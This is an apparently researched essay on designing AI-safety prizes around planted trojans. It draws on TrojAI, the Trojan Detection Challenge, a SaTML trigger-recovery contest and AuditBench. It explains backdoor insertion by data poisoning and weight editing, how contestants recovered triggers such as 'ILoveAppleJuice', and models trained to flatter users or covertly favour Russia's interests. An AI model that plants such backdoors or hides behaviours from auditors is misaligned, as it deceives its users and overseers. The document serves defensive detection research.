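# Designing safety prizes around planted defects so that reusable tools win

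## Prizes for finding planted defects, and three ways to win without a useful tool

In a planted-defect contest, the organizer hides faults in AI models or other software and rewards whoever finds them. The organizer knows where every fault is, so they can judge each entry by comparing it with a list. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave entrants neural networks and advertised a $50,000 reward for identifying which ones contained a hidden backdoor.

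Funders hope a contest will produce a tool that also finds defects other people plant maliciously, and they mostly don't care about the contest's own planted defects. A contest can pay out in full without producing such a tool, because the winning entry only has to be right about the defects one organizer planted.

### Why pay for an answer the organizer already has

Economists class prizes as pull funding, in which the funder pays for a result after somebody delivers it. Grants and research contracts are push funding, in which the funder pays before the work is done. The University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator describes push funding as paying for inputs and pull funding as paying for outputs and outcomes, wording reproduced in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping*. Challenge Works, which runs prizes, argues for them in *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) on the grounds that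 the funder pays only for final success and doesn't need to estimate what the research will cost or work out how to do it.

The entrants bear the cost of failed attempts instead. They also have to finance themselves until the prize is paid, and *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) points out that long projects therefore attract only teams that can afford to wait. Christopher Snyder, a co-author, had written earlier that pull funding should supplement direct research support, not replace it. Statecraft's interview with him, *How to Shape a Market*, discusses that point.

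Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder choosing a mechanism ask whether they can articulate the problem, whether they can specify a solution in terms that someone can verify, and whether they can identify the most capable teams in advance. They use AI safety as an example of a problem that a funder can articulate without being able to specify a solution. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks and still be unable to describe a verifiably safe system or a test for one. If the funder also can't identify the best teams, their scheme leaves little beyond general support for the field, tax credits and a relative prize, which goes to the best entry regardless of its quality. An absolute prize, which pays for reaching a stated target, requires the funder to be able to specify a solution.

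Planting defects gives a prize a checkable target. If entrants must say which of 200 models the funder tampered with, even a funder who doesn't understand the research can read off the result, whereas nobody can check a goal like "make language models safe." Clancy and colleagues note that a vague target lets the funder claim that an entry fell short and keep the money, and that teams who expect this put in less effort. An answer key that exists before the contest opens gives entrants some protection, because it leaves much less to argue about.

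The checkable target is only a stand-in for what the funder wants. In one case that Clancy and colleagues sketch, a funder sets a target so broad that most of the outcomes it pays for are far from the social optimum. "Finds the defects we planted" can easily be that broad, since programs with no further use may also meet it. The funder also still needs expert judgement, but earlier, when someone builds the hidden cases.

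### Trojans, detectors and hidden models

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted defect that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of an AI that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but a self-driving car using it could run a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The yellow square is the trigger, and altering the training data is the insertion method (another is editing the model's internal numbers directly). *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains that the trigger has to be rare in normal use or people would become suspicious. The attack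 success rate is the share of triggered inputs that cause the intended misbehavior. If the model reads 95 of 100 stop signs with sticky notes as speed limit signs, the rate is 95%.

A detector is a program that takes a model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST's *Submission* instructions specify this format, with 0.5 filled in for any missing answer. A detector does not have to identify the trigger. That is a separate task called trigger recovery, which had its own subtrack in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

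Much of the evidence on testing detectors comes from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), an IARPA programme in which NIST ran the tests. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. It described the goal as software that people could easily integrate and that would catch trojans before deployment. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report of January 2026, counts 19,264 models that the test teams made for it, roughly half with trojans, on tasks from image classification to malware analysis and large language models. Each round of testing used new models, and a public leaderboard ranked the detectors. Outsiders could enter, but fewer did than the programme's managers had hoped. Because the main teams were research groups under contract, TrojAI is only weak evidence about how a prize affects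 the people competing for it, though it is good evidence about how to test detectors.

For most detection rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. The training set was public, and teams built their detectors on it. The test set was hidden. Teams submitted programs, at most about one every 12 hours, and NIST ran them on its own machines and posted the scores on the leaderboard. The holdout set was also hidden, and NIST held it back at first to check the leaderboard scores later. In the image round of June 2020, the split was 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models.

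The answer key records which defects the organizer planted, but a model that nobody tampered with can still have weak spots of its own. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major issue throughout TrojAI. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may contain a trojan or may just have been poorly trained, and even a fully trained network with no trojan will often fail on an input crafted to fool it. The test team tried to limit the confusion by training its models to high accuracy and some robustness, but some confusion remained.

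### An invented contest, and how to score it

Suppose an organizer offers $100,000 for the best trojan detector. The organizer prepares 200 hidden models, 100 of them clean and 100 with a planted trojan, and publishes a separate set of labelled models for training. Entrants send in detectors, the organizer runs each one on the 200 hidden models, and the entrant with the highest score wins.

The usual score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random defective model above a random clean one. Suppose a detector returns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three trojaned models, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two clean ones. Pairing each trojaned model with each clean one gives six pairs. The trojaned model has the higher number in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The same calculation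 for the 200 hidden models uses 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs.

The score depends only on the order of the five numbers, so halving them all leaves it at 0.83, even though a user who treats anything above 0.5 as suspicious would then miss all three trojaned models. TrojAI's first main metric, cross-entropy, did penalize badly scaled probabilities, and it penalized confident mistakes very heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, teams then spent significant time adjusting and clipping their outputs to suit the metric, and the programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

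### Three ways to score well and learn little about trojans

The crudest way is to memorize the training cases. A detector could store a fingerprint of every training model with its label, return the stored label for those models, and return 0.5 for everything else. It would score 1.0 on the training models and 0.5 on the 200 hidden ones. Nobody would submit this deliberately, but a flexible classifier trained on too few examples comes close to it by accident. In TrojAI's image round of February 2021, the second, third and fourth submissions from one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the round's target. Memorizing can win a prize only if the organizer scores entries on models the entrants already have, which is easy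 to avoid.

An entrant can fit the test set even if the models are hidden, because each posted score reveals a little about it. Suppose the organizer of the $100,000 contest reports a score on the 200 models after every submission. An entrant writes a detector that scrambles each model file into a number and returns 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. This is a coin toss, with an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, but on any particular 200 models luck will typically move the score by three or four hundredths. The best of 100 different scramblings should score about 0.59. The entrant can do better by reversing the outputs of every version that scored below 0.5, then submitting the average of all 100 outputs as the probability. That scores about 0.79, but it falls back to 0.5 on 200 new models because the detectors contain no information about trojans.

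At one submission every 12 hours, those 100 tries would take 50 days. Real entrants do something more innocent. They change a setting, resubmit, and keep the change if the score rises, which Reese and colleagues liken to gradient ascent by hand. This does not seem to have caused much overfitting in TrojAI. At the end of round 1, several teams met the target on the holdout set as well, and NIST concluded in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that entrants collectively had not overfit the test set. The later analysis of the February 2021 round did not find test scores significantly better than holdout scores either. This is only mild reassurance for a prize, because contracted teams may have had less reason to exploit the leaderboard than strangers competing for money would. The Trojan Detection Challenge allowed five submissions a day for three months, so an entrant could see about 450 scores,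 but its organizers did not use that leaderboard to decide the final ranking.

A detector that fits the organizer's insertion method is harder to catch. Suppose all 100 trojaned models in the invented contest respond to a small coloured square somewhere in the picture. An entrant writes a detector that searches for a small patch capable of flipping the model's answer. It does very well on the training models, the hidden 200, and any further models the organizer makes the same way. Then a user runs it on a model whose trigger is a sepia tint over the whole image. The detector finds no such patch and returns a low probability. TrojAI did include whole-image colour triggers, and Reese and colleagues remark that these triggers challenge an assumption built into many detection methods, that the trigger sits in one compact spot.

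A detector can fit the insertion method without involving triggers. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) took models labelled clean or trojaned and found the 1,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that best separated the two groups. They then fitted a linear classifier to those weights, which never runs the model under inspection. They report that it works remarkably well on many TrojAI rounds and on the 2022 challenge.

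It is less clear why this works. On one TrojAI round, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing for detecting trojans, with an accuracy of 0.5, even though a trojaned model might be expected to have larger weights because a small trigger has to provoke a strong reaction. A classifier that received the size of each block of weights separately reached 0.64 on models it had not seen, but they concede that they have no strong justification for why such features should be effective. Without knowing why a feature separates one organizer's models, nobody can say whether it will work on another's. How the models were made may matter a good deal. The basic version of the classifier suited models that began from a common pre-trained one, but it could struggle to beat guessing on models that began from random weights until the researchers sorted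 each block of weights by size.

The classifier may still be useful outside contests, since it can learn another organizer's habits from a new batch of labelled models. A contest supplies such a batch, but a company that has downloaded a single model from the internet does not have one.

Reese and colleagues separate these problems with two words. Overfitting, in their usage, means that a detector has memorized the data it has seen, and they count extracting the test set through repeated submissions as a form of it. Over-specialization means doing well on the round a team built the detector for, at the expense of other kinds of data. An ordinary holdout set can expose the former and is blind to the latter, and a small sum shows why. The loss that a user suffers between the training models and some attacker's models splits into two parts:

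(training score − attacker's-model score) = (training score − holdout score) + (holdout score − attacker's-model score)

If the patch-searching detector scores 1.00 on the training models, 0.99 on a holdout set and 0.50 on models with tint triggers, the first bracket on the right (overfitting) is 0.01 and the second (over-specialization) is 0.49. For a detector tuned on the leaderboard, the same sum applies with the test score in place of the training score. The contest can estimate the first bracket because the training, test and holdout models all come from one organizer's procedure, and more holdout models will make the estimate more precise. The contest gives no information about the last term of the second bracket, even if the organizer increases the number of hidden models from 200 to 20,000.

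NIST's *Results* page also warns that scores apply to the particular dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". To check for over-specialization, the TrojAI evaluators had to run detectors from one image round on the models from two others. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on both of the others.

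## Checking for clues that the planting process leaves behind

An organizer who makes 100 clean models and 100 trojaned ones has to treat the two groups differently, and this can leave differences between them that are unrelated to the trojans. If the organizer trains the clean models in March and the trojaned ones in April, a detector that reads only the date on each file scores a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The date is a shortcut, a clue that separates planted from clean cases in the contest but has no necessary link to the defect.

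Dates are easy to remove, but clues in the weights are harder to judge. A trojan has to change the weights, and a mark that any trojan would leave can look just like a mark left by one organizer's training procedure.

### How a linear classifier tells the models apart

Huster and colleagues' linear classifier is a good case to study because they tried it on many contest rounds. The labelled models it learns from must share an architecture, meaning the same layers with the same sizes. Weight number 5,000 in one model then corresponds to weight number 5,000 in all the others.

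A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a classifier that learns from a hundred or so models. The researchers therefore select. They first train a small classifier on each block of weights separately, rank the blocks by how well those classifiers do on models they haven't seen, and keep the best 25. Without this step, a table of word embeddings with 20 million weights could crowd out a layer with 64, even if the 64 were more informative. Within the chosen blocks they treat each single weight as if it were a detector and compute

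σ = |ROC-AUC − 0.5|

A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.9 has a σ of 0.4, and so does a weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.1, since the classifier can reverse its sign. The final classifier uses the 1,000 weights with the largest σ.

The weights also need normalizing, which divides each block by its standard deviation so that models with generally larger weights don't look different for that reason alone. Subtracting a reference model helps when all the models began as copies of one public pre-trained model, because it leaves only what the later training changed. In practice, subtraction made the classifier more robust, and without it the score in TrojAI's question-answering round fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, shifting every model by the same amount can't make two groups easier to separate with a straight boundary.

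The last preparation, sorting, deals with models that began from random weights. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections moves their weights without changing the network's behavior, so weight 5,000 in one model may have nothing to do with weight 5,000 in another. After each block is sorted from smallest to largest, weight 5,000 is the 5,000th smallest in its block, which is comparable across models. Sorting also discards the weights' original positions, which can hurt when models share a starting point. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

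The table shows the classifier's leaderboard scores on six TrojAI rounds, without sorting.

| TrojAI round | Task of the models | Labelled models | Linear classifier (ROC-AUC) | Best other entry (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
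| July 2023 | reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| August 2023 | reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores are more impressive because Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while other teams generally tailored their entries to each one. The exception is February 2023, when the classifier was barely better than guessing.

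The results for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge are averages over repeated tests, each on a held-out tenth of the 250 labelled models in each task. They aren't contest scores, because the researchers had no labels for the official test models. All the models in that challenge started from random weights.

| Image task in the 2022 challenge | Without sorting (ROC-AUC) | With sorting (ROC-AUC) |
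|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting fixed the classifier's failures on three of the four tasks. Arbitrary order can't fully explain the failures, though, because the unsorted classifier did well on TrojAI's reinforcement-learning models, which also began from random weights.

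Another TrojAI team also succeeded with a different method. It fed a standard classifier summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the maximum and measures of the layer's overall structure. Reese and colleagues report that the classifier scored 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two. In several rounds, it took only about ten minutes to process all the models.

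### Why a shared start and many labels help

Models fine-tuned from the same source have similar weights, so a detector can compare each one with the source and search the small differences for anything odd. Reese and colleagues judged that this made detection "significantly easier", so TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could. It couldn't do this for large language models because training them from scratch costs too much.

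The selection step needs many labelled models because uninformative weights can separate clean models from trojaned ones by luck. Among 10 million weights that carry no information about trojans, about 100 will perfectly separate 10 clean models from 10 trojaned ones. With 50 of each, perfect separation by luck practically never happens, but the 1,000 uninformative weights that separate the groups best will still have a ROC-AUC above roughly 0.72 or below 0.28. With more labelled models, these values move toward 0.5 and the informative weights stand out.

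Huster and colleagues find that the method generally needs about 50 training models. One TrojAI language round supplied 210, but these were split across nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added the test models, which NIST had released by then, every classifier scored at least 0.6 on the holdout set, with an average of 0.77. An organizer can weaken this approach by publishing fewer labelled models. Later TrojAI rounds did this to encourage detectors that work with little data, in some cases supplying only one clean model and one trojaned one.

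The researchers present their classifier as a method that works across vision, language and reinforcement learning with little reworking. They also say that it depends on "a sufficient amount of representative training models". Both claims are fair, because the method is general but each classifier it produces reflects only the kind of models it was trained on.

It is unclear how similar the training and test models must be for the training set to count as "representative", and their own results are mixed. They trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, putting a faint watermark trigger in some and a checkerboard trigger in others. A sorted classifier trained on the watermark models scored 0.83 and 0.97 on the checkerboard models, depending on the architecture, and 1.00 and 0.99 in the other direction. It must have learned something common to both sets. But the same people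 made both sets with the same training procedure, so the classifier could have detected either a general sign of trojans or a trace of that procedure. The classifier failed in TrojAI's February 2023 round, where the training and test models differed in their triggers and in other respects.

A defender who knows which public model a suspect model came from could plant trojans in copies of that public model to make a labelled batch. The batch would be representative only if the attacker worked in a similar way, which the defender cannot check.

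### Comparing the five chat models of the SaTML contest

Entrants can also find clues by comparing the organizer's models with one another. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest they ran at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and planted a trojan with a different trigger in each. Adding a copy's trigger to the end of any request made that copy comply.

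Entrants had to recover the triggers for five models that they knew had trojans. For each model, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. To score a string, the organizers added it to 2,300 private test requests and had a separate model rate how safe the answers were. They averaged the ratings for each model and summed the five averages, and the lowest total won. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

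The contest received 12 valid entries for a prize pool of $7,000, split into $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The top three totals were −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. On a scale where using no trigger is 0% and using the planted triggers is 100%, these totals are 91%, 84% and 65%.

Both leading entries relied on embeddings. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and all five contest models began with the same embeddings. If the token "Apple" belongs only to model 4's trigger, training on the poisoned data changes its embedding much more in model 4 than in the others, so model 4's embedding of "Apple" differs from those in all four other models. The embedding of a token from model 2's trigger also differs between models 4 and 2, but much less between models 4 and 1. The winning team therefore compared model 4 with each of the other models, listed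 the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists.

For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001. That cut the number of possible five-token triggers from about 3 × 10²² to fewer than a billion, few enough for a random search to make progress. The runner-up averaged the differences instead and recovered one planted trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice". For model 5, the high-scoring tokens were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, which helped the runner-up guess "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The guess lacked only the planted trigger's exclamation mark.

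The comparison made the most difference on Model 5. The two leading entries scored −6.7 and −7.3 on it, close to the planted trigger's −7.5, while no other entry got below −1.3. The third-placed entry didn't compare the supplied models, but on the other four models combined it was only slightly behind the runner-up (−20.8 against −22.4). It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined its best strings and kept those that made harmful answers more likely.

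The winning method compared the contest models' embeddings with one another, which a defender with only one suspect model can't do. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several models with identical starting embeddings and different poisoned data, and they ask for methods that don't need them. The nearest substitute is to compare the suspect model with the public original, LLaMA-2. This would show which tokens' embeddings changed during fine-tuning, but those would include common words from the ordinary fine-tuning data. Comparing the five contest models with one another largely cancels those changes because all five were trained on the same ordinary data. A defender with only the original would probably get a longer and noisier list of suspect tokens.

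Some of the entrants' methods would carry over to real defense work. For models 1 and 4, the winning team noticed that the model tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, and searched for tokens that made this refusal less likely. This search needs only the suspect model. For model 4, it found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. But the team had help that a defender might lack. They knew that a trigger existed and roughly how long it was, and they could check candidates with the organizers' safety-rating model. The organizers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the trojans strong, and they leave open whether the winning methods would work at a lower rate.

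### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A defender who does have the original model can sometimes learn a lot from it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have an odd trait. Twenty were trained on documents full of false facts, six on bad advice about topics such as medicine or finance, six on a game in which the model hides a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

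The researchers fed 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, to each fine-tuned model and to the model it was fine-tuned from. They recorded the middle layer's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, for the first five tokens of each piece. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's, averaged the differences, and translated the result into words with a standard tool. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "culinary". Across the types of model they tested, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic.

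They then gave these readings to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the readings and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. With the readings alone, it identified the purpose for 82%. A chat-only agent, which had no readings but could ask 50 questions, did so for 39%. On details, the agent with readings earned a high grade on 30% of models, and the best chat-only agent did so on 1%.

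Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its error by favoring cake-related text whatever the input. When they removed the trace from three of the models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

Most of these models have no trigger, so the study isn't evidence about trojan detection as such. It does matter to an organizer who plants defects by the same kind of narrow fine-tuning. If all the planted models and none of the clean ones have been narrowly fine-tuned, an entrant can win by detecting the fine-tuning. The resulting tool would flag a harmless model fine-tuned on recipes. The researchers found that broad training, such as turning a raw language model into a chat assistant, leaves little or no trace of this kind. They warn that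 narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for real ones, and recommend mixing unrelated data into the training to make them more realistic.

### A check before launch

Before publishing anything, the organizer can play the part of a lazy entrant and try to win without looking for trojans. That means training simple classifiers on the labelled models, using three kinds of information:

- the weights, with Huster and colleagues' classifier and with plain summary statistics for each layer;
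- the file metadata, such as dates, sizes, names, number formats and software versions;
- the training statistics, such as the number of training steps, the final error and the accuracy on clean inputs.

The organizer scores each classifier on models it did not train on. With 100 clean and 100 trojaned held-out models, a classifier that guesses at random will score within about 0.08 of 0.5 nineteen times out of twenty, so a score of 0.6 deserves a closer look. With 25 of each, the margin is about 0.16, and the check will detect only strong clues. The organizer should also train on at least as many labelled models as entrants will get, because entrants may otherwise find a clue that the check missed for lack of training data.

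TrojAI provides some precedent. While building a round on Android malware detectors, the test team tried existing detection methods on the models because they wanted the round to be difficult. The best method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one type of attack. In another round, the models classified network traffic as benign or malicious. The team issued a second version with randomized network addresses so that the models could not learn to rely on particular addresses.

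Organizers should check training statistics because they often let them vary unintentionally. After TrojAI's image round of February 2021, the evaluators found that the accuracy of two teams' detectors shifted by four to five percentage points on average with the number of passes through a model's training data, which nobody had controlled. Filtering models by score can also introduce differences. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on clean questions and on triggered ones. If an organizer applies such a filter only to trojaned models, those that pass may differ from the clean models in ways unrelated to the trigger, so the threshold for clean questions should apply to both groups.

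The best protection is to process the clean models the same way as the trojaned ones. An organizer who plants trojans by fine-tuning can also fine-tune each clean model without planting one, using the same starting model, number of steps and amount of new data. The data for the clean models can even contain the trigger, as long as the examples with the trigger keep their correct answers.

In a TrojAI experiment on language models, the evaluators trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to tell inputs that set off its trojan from inputs that didn't. With ordinary text for comparison, the classifiers did quite well even at the input, before the model had computed anything, probably because they only had to detect that the trigger was there. To match the comparison text more closely, the evaluators added the trigger's last word as a decoy, and the score at the input dropped to chance.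 The best score across the layers still averaged 0.935, exactly as before, so the decoy had removed a shortcut without removing the signal in the deeper layers.

If a simple classifier succeeds in the pre-launch check, the organizer has to find out which clue it uses and whether a real attacker would leave the same one.

| Clue | Would a real attacker leave it? | What the organizer can do |
|---|---|---|
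| File dates, names or software versions | Only by accident | Save all the models again in one batch |
| Longer training or lower accuracy | Sometimes | Use one training schedule and one quality bar for both groups |
| Changes from a public starting model | Yes, if the attacker altered a public model | Keep the clue, and fine-tune the clean models from the same start |
| Several related models with different triggers | Rarely | Use different starting models, or show each detector one model at a time |
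| A large labelled batch from the same maker | No | Publish fewer labelled models |

The third row is the hardest to decide. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender who recognizes the original can subtract it, as Huster and colleagues do, so a contest that allows this tests something useful. But harmless users also fine-tune and upload public models, so the clean models need fine-tuning as well.

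An organizer should rebuild the set if a simple classifier succeeds by detecting the processing, but not every time one succeeds. Rebuilding every time would have made TrojAI discard most of the rounds in the first table, and perhaps some good detectors along with them. It would also remove careless attackers from the contest, and they are presumably common. Sham models can show what the classifier is detecting. If it separates sham models from untouched ones about as well as it separates trojaned from untouched, it is detecting the processing. If it gives sham and untouched models similar scores and still picks out the trojaned ones, it has found something closer to the trojan, at least for trojans inserted in that way. Learning more requires trying other insertion methods.

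The check takes little computing time compared with training the models. TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, so rebuilding a set of 200 would take 1,000 to 2,000 processor-hours. It makes sense to check a pilot batch of about 50 first, when fixing a blatant clue means rebuilding only a quarter as many models, and to repeat the check on the full set before launch.

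## Varying the planted defects and how they are inserted

A set of models can pass the shortcut check and still come from a single recipe. Suppose an organizer plants 100 trojans by running one script 100 times, with a new random seed and trigger each time. The organizer will learn little about how well a detector finds trojans planted by a different script, which an attacker will probably use.

Pollsters have the same problem if they interview 100 people on one street and want to know about the whole city. Suppose a detector catches 80% of trojans on average, but its rate varies between insertion methods with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the organizer uses m methods and n planted models in total, the standard error of the measured rate, as an estimate of the average over all methods, is about

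√(0.20²/m + 0.12/n)

where 0.12 is the variance that remains within a method (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.20²). With 100 models from one method, the standard error is 20 points. With 1,000 models from that method it is still 20 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term. Spreading the original 100 models over four methods brings it down to 11 points, and over ten methods to 7. The 20-point spread is invented, and the formula flatters the organizer by treating their methods as a random draw from the ones attackers use.

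### What an organizer can vary

Most of the variations in this table come from TrojAI rounds or from attacks that Reese and colleagues review.

| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trigger type | a coloured patch, a tint over the whole picture, a patch that works only in one position, a rare word, a common idiom, a topic |
| Resulting behaviour | a wrong label, a missed object, a harmful answer, an advertisement after a correct answer |
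| Insertion method | training data with false labels, training data with a trigger but true labels, falsified preference ratings, direct editing of weights |
| Strength | the attack success rate, which depends partly on the share of poisoned data |
| Model family | architecture, size, training from scratch or from a public model |
| Training settings | learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data |

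A new kind of trigger can be enough to defeat a detector. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) tested four existing defences on backdoors triggered by ordinary objects in photographs. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified the right target label in only 16% of the models.

How easily a trojan can be detected also depends on the behaviour it causes. TrojAI's first trojans for large language models made a model answer one fixed phrase with another. These were easy to detect because a model fine-tuned on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given "mercury". The evaluators later trained models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a made-up product. Those models also produced advertisements that weren't in their training data, so there was no fixed response to look for.

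TrojAI varied its insertion methods less than its triggers, and mostly inserted trojans by poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues also describe BadEdit, which directly edits a language model's stored associations. It needs only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the trojans often work nearly 100% of the time. A detector that looks for traces of long fine-tuning might well miss a trojan inserted this way.

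Varying the training settings and the trigger may be more useful than adding architectures. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors performed well despite changes in architecture or source data, but were extremely sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes.

The factors should also vary independently. If all the weight-edited models have word triggers and all the models trained on poisoned data have topic triggers, nobody can tell which difference made a detector fail.

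### One training detail in TrojAI's language models

The TrojAI experiment with decoy words also showed how much a single detail of insertion can matter. The evaluators used 40 of the 209 language models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round, some of which had several trojans. For each trojan, they built a linear probe by taking the difference between a layer's average activations on triggered and untriggered inputs, then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that direction. Such a probe detects triggered inputs rather than trojaned models, and building it requires knowing the trigger.

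The models differed in learning rate, batch size, share of poisoned data (1% or 2%), number of training passes (1 to 16) and whether training changed all the weights or only a small add-on. They also differed in whether the poisoned examples placed the target text (the words the trojan should make the model produce) immediately after the trigger or at a random point later in the text.

When the target text came immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each trojan had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.998 (standard deviation 0.003). When the placement was random, the mean was 0.865 (standard deviation 0.035). Both means are slightly inflated because the evaluators picked the best layer using the test data, but that can't explain the gap. Placement had a correlation of 0.94 with the probe's score. Among the other training settings, the highest correlation was 0.32, for the small add-on, and the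 rest were below 0.15.

An organizer who always put the target text directly after the trigger would have concluded that probes are almost perfect, and would have had little reason to suspect that placement mattered more than, say, doubling the share of poisoned data.

The experiment also shows why it helps to vary factors independently. Trojans with higher attack success rates seemed easier to detect, but much of that effect was due to placement, since immediate placement evidently made trojans both more reliable and easier to detect. The correlation between attack success rate and the probe's score was 0.82 across all the trojans, but only 0.48 among those with immediate placement and −0.20 among those with random placement.

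### Weaker trojans, and the filter that removes them

The official April 2024 round accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Given those correlations, this rule probably excluded many models with randomly placed target text.

Organizers have good reason to filter out trojans that hardly ever work, since it's doubtful whether a model with such a trojan should count as trojaned. TrojAI set aside 28,235 models, more than it released, because they either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. But Reese and colleagues point out that a weak trojan may suit an attacker who can try repeatedly or reach many users, and that it needs fewer poisoned examples. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries. If the organizer removes every weak trojan, the contest can't test whether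 a detector would catch one.

The TrojAI evaluators tested this on models that the filters had excluded. They took models from the August 2023 question-answering round that did well on clean questions but scored below the round's threshold of 0.75 on triggered ones, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. They then reran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on these models. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfit to strong trojans in that round.

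In the April 2024 round, the evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, and reran each team's best detector on them. The top four detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test set, but their scores on these weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

The size of that fall is uncertain. The official test set also had only 12 models, so a perfect score was partly luck, and detectors chosen for a perfect score will tend to do worse on any new set. If the retest compared the 12 weak trojans with 6 clean models, a guessing detector would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 0.2 and 0.8. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the question-answering trojans were also weak and the detectors still caught them. Together, these results mean an organizer can't assume a detector will handle weak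 trojans, and has to include some.

A practical approach is to plant trojans in two or three bands of strength, record each trojan's attack success rate, and report detection separately for each band. Strength isn't always easy to control. A separate SaTML contest in 2024 planted 16 trojans in one image classifier. According to Reese and colleagues, the trojans with patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of images, but those triggered by everyday objects such as a fork or a chair worked on only 18% to 43%. If a detector misses the object triggers in such a contest, the cause could be the type of trigger or the weakness of the trojans.

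### Hidden behaviours trained in four ways

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept the defects the same and varied how they were inserted. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. The behaviours include flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of them lack the specific trigger of a trojan, but an auditor still has to find something that somebody planted and that the model doesn't disclose when asked.

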